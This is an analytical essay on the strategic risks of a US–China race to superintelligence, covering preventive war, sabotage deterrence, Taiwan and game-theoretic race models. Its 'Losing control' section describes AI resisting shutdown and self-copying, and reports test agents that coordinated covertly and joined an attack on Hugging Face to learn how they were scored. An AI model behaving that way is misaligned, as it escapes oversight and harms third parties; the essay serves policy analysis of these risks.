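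Threatening a strike could be useful even if the strike wouldn't destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Many academics see little point in destroying 90 per cent of them, since the rest would be devastating. The American government has long disagreed, holding that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A state that expected to lose only two might make threats it wouldn't otherwise dare to make.

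### From ideas to power

A superintelligence might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but building a million of them would take longer. Fearon expects the delay to come from factories, thousands of small decisions and disagreements about those decisions. The armed forces would also have to learn how to use the drones. He suspects that the biggest military gains would go to the state that used AI to make its arms industry more efficient, and that doing so would depend more on good government than on having the best AI.

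One reply is that AI would speed up production too. Pimpale expects it to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, because so much aerospace work is desk work. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration takes another 21 or 22 per cent.

Yet if AI did all of that work for free, the companies' costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, because the other 31 to 51 per cent goes mainly on making and launching rockets. To reach a factor of ten, they would have to cut those remaining costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Some of that money also pays for desk work, and the price of many components mostly reflects design and testing, so Pimpale could be right about the 2030s, but his figures are not evidence that a country could do this in six months.

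Governments that feel threatened can expand production quickly. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled each year on average. At that rate, output grows by only about 40 per cent in six months. Robots that build robots might expand production much faster.

The first state's advantage would depend most on how fast AI progressed and how much this surprised others. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if most of the world didn't expect it, but otherwise saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of experts in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological development would become over ten times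 faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

A state might also have an advantage and not use it. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly. The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviets from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, though America had only about 50 bombs that summer, which limited its advantage. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to be as hard to keep as the one on the bomb, because Chinese laboratories would be close behind.

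Military superiority doesn't always bring obedience. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get what it wanted. Believers in a decisive advantage prefer to cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which Hernán Cortés landed with a few hundred men and brought down an empire. But Cortés had help from smallpox and many thousands of local allies.

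A commenter on Grace's post replied that a superintelligence might recruit local allies too. It might also provide the police and administrators that occupying armies usually lack. Vietnam is therefore a useful comparison only if superintelligence brings better bombs but not millions of robots that can patrol the streets.

### Harms that need no decisive advantage

A state with superintelligence could do great harm to a nuclear rival even without being able to conquer it. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. America's nuclear weapons would be less likely to deter this attack than one on its own territory, because China may care more about Taiwan than America does. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders on the battlefield, since attackers must expose themselves by crossing open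 ground. But if American leaders believed that a superintelligence had already hacked their satellites and ships, they might back down without a fight.

Espionage can also change the outcome of a negotiation. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan asked for a battleship fleet seven-tenths the size of America's. American codebreakers read the Japanese delegates' instructions and learned that Japan would settle for six-tenths, so the Americans held out for that and got it. A state whose superintelligence could break into most government networks might have this advantage in every negotiation.

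Economic dependence could outlast any single crisis. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, and Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week. A country whose hospitals, banks and power stations relied on a foreign superintelligence would have much more to lose if the supplier cut it off. The country's payments would help fund the supplier's next system, while its own engineers and programmers would get less practice.

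The first states to have a powerful technology can also write rules that favour themselves. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute doubts that coming second, third or fourth to nuclear weapons mattered as much during the Cold War as it would have in the Second World War. But coming sixth did matter, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a bomb before 1967. China qualified with its first test in 1964, while India, the sixth country to test a bomb, was too late in 1974. A treaty on superintelligence could have a similar cut-off date, and a country that missed it by a year might have to choose between going without superintelligence and breaking the rules.

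Fearon worries most about weapons of mass destruction in the hands of individuals and small groups. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, he has no doubt that some of the world's eight billion people would do it. Governments have more reason to hold back, because an enemy could retaliate and the disease could spread to their own people. Small groups have had trouble making and delivering such weapons on a large scale, but a disease that spreads by itself would remove much of that difficulty. Fearon hopes AI would be equally good at designing vaccines.

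This danger depends more on who gets a copy than on who is first. If DeepSeek built a superintelligence and published the weights, terrorists could download them and rent chips to run the model.

### Whether it matters which state is first

Aschenbrenner thinks it matters enormously which state gets superintelligence first, because a dictator who had it might never lose power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to obey. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. Robot soldiers could be completely loyal, and Aschenbrenner expects AI to watch every citizen and detect lies almost perfectly. He cites China's detention of about a million Uyghurs and its crackdown in Hong Kong as reasons not to trust the Chinese Communist Party with such power.

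These are good reasons to fear a Chinese monopoly, but robots could be just as loyal to an American president, general or chief executive. In a report that Fearon cites, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that any of these people might carry out a coup using a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. Mateusz argues that a race meant to protect democracy could leave power with a small ruling class. Amadori and colleagues think the winning state might not remain stable.

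An American monopoly could be dangerous for other countries even if American democracy survived. The United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that didn't exist. People in other countries, including allies, would have no vote on how the United States used a superintelligence.

Elections, courts and a free press make abuse by an American government less likely and easier to stop. They work partly because a government needs many people to carry out its orders, and those people can resign or talk to reporters, which an AI workforce built to obey would not do. In October 1973, for example, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. A third official carried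 out the order, but the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency.

America's political advantage over China would therefore be greatest at first and could shrink as the US government replaced people with AI. A superintelligence that one American could command alone might be more dangerous than a Chinese one that needed the agreement of many officials. Given the two countries' current institutions, an American monopoly would probably be less dangerous than a Chinese one, especially if Congress and the courts could stop the president from using the system alone.

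## Whether fear of a rival's superintelligence could cause a war

A government that expects a rival to dominate it with a superintelligence might attack before the rival can build one. Such a war is unlikely while leaders doubt that superintelligence is close. The risk could rise quickly if they came to believe it was, even if they were wrong.

### Why a state might attack first

A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, and pre-emptively because it thinks the rival is about to attack. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massing in the Sinai. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq was years away from a nuclear weapon.

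A state that fears a growing rival can build up its own forces instead of attacking, but Military Strategy Magazine points out that the state's safety would still depend partly on what the rival decides to do. A successful attack would remove the danger, and the temptation to launch one is very old. An essay from the Hoover Institution calls the Peloponnesian War, which began in 431 BC, the original preventive war.

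A rough calculation shows what leaders would have to believe. Let a be the chance that a rival will get superintelligence and become far stronger, b the chance that it would then subjugate them, s the chance that an attack would prevent this, and e the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If they think subjugation is as bad as nuclear war, and ignore the other costs, an attack looks worthwhile when

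a × b × s > e.

A leader who puts a and b at 50 per cent and s at 40 per cent would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. One who thinks superintelligence is mostly hype, and puts a at 2 per cent but b and s the same, would accept only 0.4 per cent. If nuclear war is ten times as bad as subjugation, the first leader's limit falls to 1 per cent.

All four numbers are beliefs, and a false belief can lead to war as easily as a true one. Fearon may be right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, but a leader who disagreed could still attack. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends less on the actual rate of progress than on what leaders expect.

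### When an attack becomes likely

The most direct study of the question is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper about AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four main variables, which correspond fairly closely to the terms in the calculation:

- how the balance of power is likely to shift;
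- how well the different ways of preventing the shift would work;
- what they would cost;
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, either because it will attack or because it will make extreme demands once it is stronger.

They conclude that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to risk an attack.

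Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. RAND kept both conclusions when it retitled the paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

The second conclusion follows, even though the state that is behind has more to fear, because a state that already has the technology knows it is possible. It could also use its AI to plan the attack and defend itself against retaliation, so s would be higher and e lower. If America reached superintelligence first, the most dangerous period might therefore come just afterwards, when China was a few months behind and Washington was deciding whether to let it catch up.

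The American response to China's nuclear program is some evidence that war is unlikely. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about cooperating, without success. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. America had thousands of nuclear weapons then and China had none, so an attack would have been much less risky than one on China today.

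Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a reason not to be too confident that fear of a rival's superintelligence won't cause a war. Japan's leaders knew that America's economy was far larger than theirs, but an American oil embargo was draining their reserves and they expected to be weaker if they waited. Mueller cites the attack as a case of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate.

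By racing to build superintelligence, the United States may give China a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, they argue, a rival should see an American project as a threat to its survival, unless it doesn't realise how important superintelligence is, doesn't know about the project, or thinks it can win the race.

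The third exception probably describes China best now. Its models are only about half a year behind, so it has little reason to despair. Mueller adds that China might be content to let America develop superintelligence first, steal what it can, and then put the technology to better use. It would make no sense for China to bomb the laboratories whose work it hoped to copy. A close race may therefore be less likely to provoke a Chinese attack than one in which America's lead is growing.

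### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In a summary on an online forum, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, they argue that a state racing for dominance endangers every other state whether it loses control of its AI or keeps it. Other states may therefore sabotage the project, from covertly degrading a training run to physically damaging data centres. If all states expect this, the threat should deter them from seeking an AI monopoly.

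The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Mazarr explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

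Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had already criticised MAIM. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered the critics. The dispute is mostly about whether MAIM can meet four requirements.

Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a bid in any year. If a spy agency detected 90 per cent of real bids and raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one, slightly more than half of its alarms would be false.

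MAIM's defenders can reply that a state doesn't have to guess from satellite photographs, because it can also hack companies and recruit their employees. That is a fair point about American companies, whose security is too weak to stop a determined state. But if they improve it to protect their model weights, China will find it harder to tell what they are doing. Detection also depends on the speed of progress. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says China would probably have time to notice and respond if the leap to superintelligence took months or years. It might not notice a sudden breakthrough in time.

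Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about an intelligence explosion, but it has no clear starting point. Anthropic estimates that its models already lead about a quarter of its AI research, and nobody has established whether a state should threaten war when the share led by AI reaches 50 per cent, 90 per cent or some other level. A high threshold could leave no time to act, while a low one would mean threatening war over ordinary commercial research. Rendall and colleagues, citing a critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, find it hard to imagine China or America going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

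David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needed changes before it could work as a deterrent. The two governments could discuss where the line should be, but Mueller warns that a rival who knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it, whereas a vaguer threat might keep the rival further away.

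Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hitting only a few would probably achieve little against the United States. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre has about as much computing power as 1.2 million H100s. On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia makes chips with that much computing power in about 18 days. Rebuilding the site would take far longer, but the owner could move its work elsewhere, and backup copies of the model weights would survive.

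China is more vulnerable because Huawei would need about 16 months to replace the same amount of computing power at its 2026 rate of production. The threat might therefore deter China more than America.

Sabotage by hacking is cheaper and easier to deny. Around 2009 the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges by making them spin at the wrong speeds. Iran replaced them within months. A similar delay could be more useful in AI if the race were close. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might settle for a limited attack that removed the American lead. At present, that would mean delaying the United States by roughly half a year.

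Even if sabotage worked, it might not deter a state from bidding for dominance. A state whose bid failed would lose its project, but might be no worse off than if it had never tried. A threat to retaliate against the saboteur's own AI is also weak if the saboteur was already losing. Mueller compares this to chess, where a player would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it, so MAIM could encourage both sides to race in secret.

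To prevent escalation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear which kinds of sabotage they would use first, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But limiting the damage might also make an attack more tempting. Katzke and Futerman note that a conventional strike or a cyberattack could be more likely because it seems less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation. Mueller mentions the opposite idea of putting likely targets near civilians so that an attacker will expect a stronger response.

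Rendall and colleagues warn of another danger from secret attacks. If hackers had quietly disabled a country's weapons, its leaders might enter a crisis thinking they could win, while the other side was just as confident. Mazarr and his co-authors fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both sides watching for a moment that nobody can define.

As MAIM predicts, states that fear a rival's AI will probably try some covert sabotage, whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine. It is much less clear that MAIM would work as a plan, because the threat of sabotage might not make a government give up a project it thought its survival depended on.

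Mazarr thinks the problem is less acute, because superintelligence is likely to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. No single moment would then give either side a reason to attack. He sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders expect such a moment. But he accepts that a single clear threshold would change this, and an intelligence explosion might create one.

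### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the Kreps et al. collection that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. She builds on political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The problem is worse when nobody can tell defensive from offensive preparations. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while each was still learning what the other could do and would tolerate.

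AI is harder to observe than missiles, because much of its progress is in code and data. Kreps therefore thinks faster progress could be safer if governments could follow it through published test results, the scale of training and the amount of compute in use. She also expects AGI to help. It could predict how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and rivals whose systems gave similar forecasts might be less likely to misread each other.

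Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, replies in the same volume that racing is itself the danger, because companies competing to be first cut corners. By 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held one back for many months. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

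Whether a shorter period of danger lowers the total risk of war depends on how much the annual risk rises. If the chance of war is 1 per cent a year, the total over ten years is nearly 10 per cent. Over two years at the same annual risk, the total is about 2 per cent, but if the annual risk rises above about 5 per cent, the two-year total is higher than the ten-year one. A sprint to superintelligence could easily raise the annual risk that much, since Burdette and Demelash expect the pressure to attack to be greatest when change is rapid.

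According to the abstract of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might strengthen the pressure to attack, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large the danger is or when it will come. If it does discourage them, removing the uncertainty could be harmful. A government with proof that a rival would have superintelligence in three months might attack out of fear, when it would have held back if it were unsure.

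The case for openness is stronger than the case for speed, but the two may conflict. Kreps concedes that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. The incentive to hide progress grows as superintelligence gets closer, so states might be least transparent in the last stage of the race.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller divides the ways of discouraging a preventive attack into three groups, the first of which he calls "protect and preempt". A state can hide its AI facilities, harden them or spread them out so that an attack would probably fail. America's AI industry is already large and varied enough to be a difficult target. However, protection is expensive, an attacker needs only one weak point, and companies may resist measures that slow them down. The group also includes striking the enemy's weapons before it can use them, which could start the war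 the state was trying to avoid.

The second approach, threatening retaliation, costs less for a country that already has powerful armed forces. It probably works well against a missile strike on American soil, which nobody could launch anonymously. It works less well against a corrupted training run or the unexplained death of a researcher. An attacker may doubt that America would risk a war over something so small, or may hope that nobody will find out who did it. Mueller therefore thinks better ways of tracing attacks are worth having under any strategy.

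The third approach is reassurance, in which the leading state tries to convince its rival that life under its lead would be tolerable, for instance by sharing technology or being open about its aims. Mueller considers this ambitious between Washington and Beijing at present, partly because reputations change slowly and governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. A lasting flow of benefits that stops if the rival misbehaves is more credible than a promise.

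These approaches can work against each other. A country can't both make its data centres invulnerable and leave them exposed to reassure its rival, as MAIM would require. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's hostility but also improve its ability to attack. Spreading out and duplicating data centres creates fewer of these trade-offs, because it makes an attack less useful without threatening anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts this sort of resilience at the centre of its strategy.

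Mueller also advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its power. American leaders could follow this advice without giving anything up, but they have largely ignored it. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" is close to what a Chinese official would need to quote to argue for a preventive attack. American companies trying to attract investors also have reason to make their technology sound decisive.

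### Taiwan

A war over superintelligence may be most likely to start with a crisis over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to turn into war.

If Beijing feared it was losing the race, it could blockade Taiwan to cut off America's supply of new chips without attacking American soil. Suppose that AI progress follows effective compute, and that American compute grows 7.5-fold in a normal year but only threefold in a year without new chips. Threefold growth normally takes about six and a half months, so a year-long blockade would set America back about five and a half months, nearly its whole present lead.

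China would gain that much only if its own progress didn't slow, which is doubtful because its companies also use smuggled and rented Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. A blockade would also be too slow to stop a nearly finished project, since the company would already have its chips. China would be more tempted to use one to slow a long race than to stop a superintelligence at the last minute.

Invading Taiwan would not give China the chips either. The factories there depend on foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, and might not survive the fighting. In a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its most important chip factories if China invaded.

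A crisis that began for other reasons, such as a Taiwanese election or a collision at sea, could still turn into a conflict over AI. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan either side might attack the other's AI industry, to pressure its government or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Once the two countries were fighting, a strike on a data centre would no longer mean starting a war, so one of the main reasons for restraint would be gone. Each government might also suspect that the other was using the war to get to superintelligence first.

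America's dependence on Taiwan for chips gives it a strong reason to defend the island, which may deter China, but it also means that America could lose its lead in AI if it backed down. Building chip factories in the United States would make a blockade less damaging, but it might also lead China to conclude that America had less reason to fight for Taiwan.

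## Whether racing to be first makes a country safer

A country that reaches superintelligence first without provoking a war could still lose control of what it has built. Racing makes this more likely if it leaves developers less time for safety work, but holding back could let a rival get there first. Whether racing makes a country safer depends on how much danger the extra speed adds and how bad it would be if a rival won.

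### Losing control

Developers could lose control of a superintelligence because they train AI partly by rewarding good results. They can see what a system does but often not why, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence might behave very differently once in use. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist shutdown. It could copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running. The state that built the system would then no longer direct it, despite owning the data centre.

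The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's test of its agents, provides some evidence about today's systems. *Brief independent investigation*, published in August 2026 by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company learned on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

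So present systems will sometimes break rules to score well, and a leading company may not notice for days. This is weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to take power, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack and moved to contain them once it knew what they had done. A superintelligence would presumably be much harder to catch, though its developers might have better ways of training it by then.

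Researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition could push developers to neglect safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so caution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

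A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, and one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 choose the same safety level s, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth s, so the team gains εs. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the lower safety reduces the value of winning by ε, for an average loss of ε/2. The gain exceeds the loss whenever s is above 1/2, so both teams cut safety until s = 1/2.

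The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team has a one-in-four chance of a safe victory. If both had chosen complete safety, there would have been no risk of disaster and each would have had a one-in-two chance of winning. With other numbers, the teams settle at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for other cases:

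| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams with half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, but μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by cutting safety. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, as does a higher μ, which means skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

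Surprisingly, teams can be more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities, because the leader's safety then depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to below s − Δ. It won't try if that would leave it worse off than letting the leader win. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to complete safety, where e is the enmity between the teams. For enemies with e = 1, a lead of 0.6 allows 60 per cent safety and a lead of 0.1 only 10 per cent, so two teams that know they are nearly level take almost no precautions.

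This seems to conflict with the view that governments should be open about their progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and other recent work, developers can change speed as they go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a study by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Both results can be right. Knowing that a rival is close makes cutting corners more tempting when no agreement is possible, but once two sides have agreed to slow down, each needs to see whether the other is keeping its word. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

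The model has only one round, and every precaution in it slows development, whereas in practice some safety work also improves the product. It also assumes that nobody thinks a rival's victory is worse than a disaster, though some people in Washington or Beijing may well think so.

### When racing is rational

Many people who want to race see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when this is true.

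In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is below one half. Racing is the best choice whatever the rival does if

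(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 per cent, which makes the gain 16. The table gives one country's expected payoffs for two values of c:

| Cost of the added danger | It races alone | Neither races | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 |
| c = 20 | 56 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

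When the model sets the harm from accelerating at 10, each country races and both end up with a payoff of 50, instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. When the harm is 20, neither gains by being the first to accelerate, so restraint is stable if each trusts the other. But if the rival is racing, joining in is still the better choice, because the model applies the full harm to both countries as soon as either accelerates. Restraint by one side doesn't reduce that harm, even if the careful country gets to AGI first.

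Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. With the numbers above, a cost of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI each year, restraint is stable if a year in which both countries hold back is worth at least 0.67 more to each than a year of racing alone. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 6. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems far off.

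In any given year, a country would probably do better by racing alone than by holding back, because it would have better products to sell. But two countries that agree to hold back can each threaten to race permanently if the other breaks the agreement. Restraint can then last if AGI is distant enough and restraint is better for both countries than a permanent race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In their model the danger depends on who wins. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of experts, and a state that pauses and wins has none. Winning safely is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −L, where L is the cost of losing control. If a rival's safe victory is worth 0, their formulas give the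 following results for two evenly matched states with fairly low uncertainty about the technology:

- if L is below about 1.6, both states race;
- if L is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and trust decides between them;
- if L is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

An L of 1.6 isn't very high. It means that the loss in going from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times the gain in going from defeat to victory. People who think human extinction would be far worse than Chinese domination will set L well above 1.6, while anyone who would rather die than live under that domination will set it below zero and want to race.

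If one state has a clear lead, and would win four times out of five when both make the same choice, a mutual pause becomes stable only when L reaches about 3.1, because the state behind has more to gain by cutting corners. Above that level, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, because the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does. If L is just below 3.1, the leader pauses and the other state races.

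A "pause" is unusually attractive in this model because a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. If a pausing state still had a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, a mutual pause between equals would need an L of about 2.0 instead of 1.6, which isn't a huge change. But a real moratorium would also deny everyone the benefits of superintelligence while it lasted.

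Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, when experts signed open letters and governments founded safety institutes. Trump has since put winning first, so the trend in Washington is less clear than they suggest. Two of the seven also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. But anyone can rerun their formulas with other numbers.

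The two papers disagree mainly about what one careful country can achieve. Abraham and colleagues assume that a rival's recklessness does the same harm whatever a country does. Roussel and colleagues assume that a careful state prevents catastrophe if it wins, so a state that fears catastrophe enough should be careful even if no other state is. The second assumption seems closer to the truth about loss of control, because that danger comes from the system somebody builds. The first is closer for dangers such as war, which a race can cause before anyone wins.

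Other models give broadly similar results. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that dangers which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), when players must be either always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety becomes stable only when the risk of disaster from unsafe development reaches 51.5 per cent. That threshold is high, especially as a disaster in this game wipes out only the unsafe player's winnings.

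### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are well informed. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, in part because a rival could launch a preventive attack.

Another danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. To gain such an advantage, it would probably have to improve too quickly for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to check whether the methods that controlled last month's system still work on this month's. The last danger is that whoever commands the system could use it to stage a coup at home.

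Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each side if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

10q > 2q + (1 − q),

which is true if q is above one in nine. Verification could then be far from perfect and still be good enough.

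But this depends on being left behind being only slightly worse than a race. If the side that holds back alone gets −20 instead of 0, it needs to be 72 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. People who fear a decisive Chinese advantage will think −20 is closer to the truth. Katzke and Futerman can reply that if a race is likely to end in war or loss of control, its payoff should also be far below 1, which makes holding back less risky.

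In one example, racing is rational. The United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, the United States should build its own. If an agreement could cut the chance of a Chinese one to 5 per cent, it should not. The decision therefore depends partly on what diplomacy could achieve, and a government that has already decided to race may never find that out.

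Someone can also escape the trap by rejecting its first assumption, that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. If the advantages are large but not decisive, coming second is tolerable, and a country can try to stay ahead in AI generally without racing to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say much the same about general technological leadership.

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI. A country has to avoid all three to get what it wanted. Suppose either the United States or China will be first. The middle estimate of Chinese success given earlier then implies a 74 per cent chance that the United States wins. If it also has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding war and an 85 per cent chance of keeping control, its chance of avoiding all three risks is about 60 per cent. These figures are only illustrative,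 and 60 per cent might still be better than the alternatives.

They expect a race to increase the risk of losing control by taking time and money from safety research, making it harder for America and China to do that research together, and encouraging secrecy. The least cautious developer might also decide the outcome for everyone, and a race increases the number of developers who are close enough for their mistakes to matter. If ten developers each independently have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead.

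### The case for staying ahead

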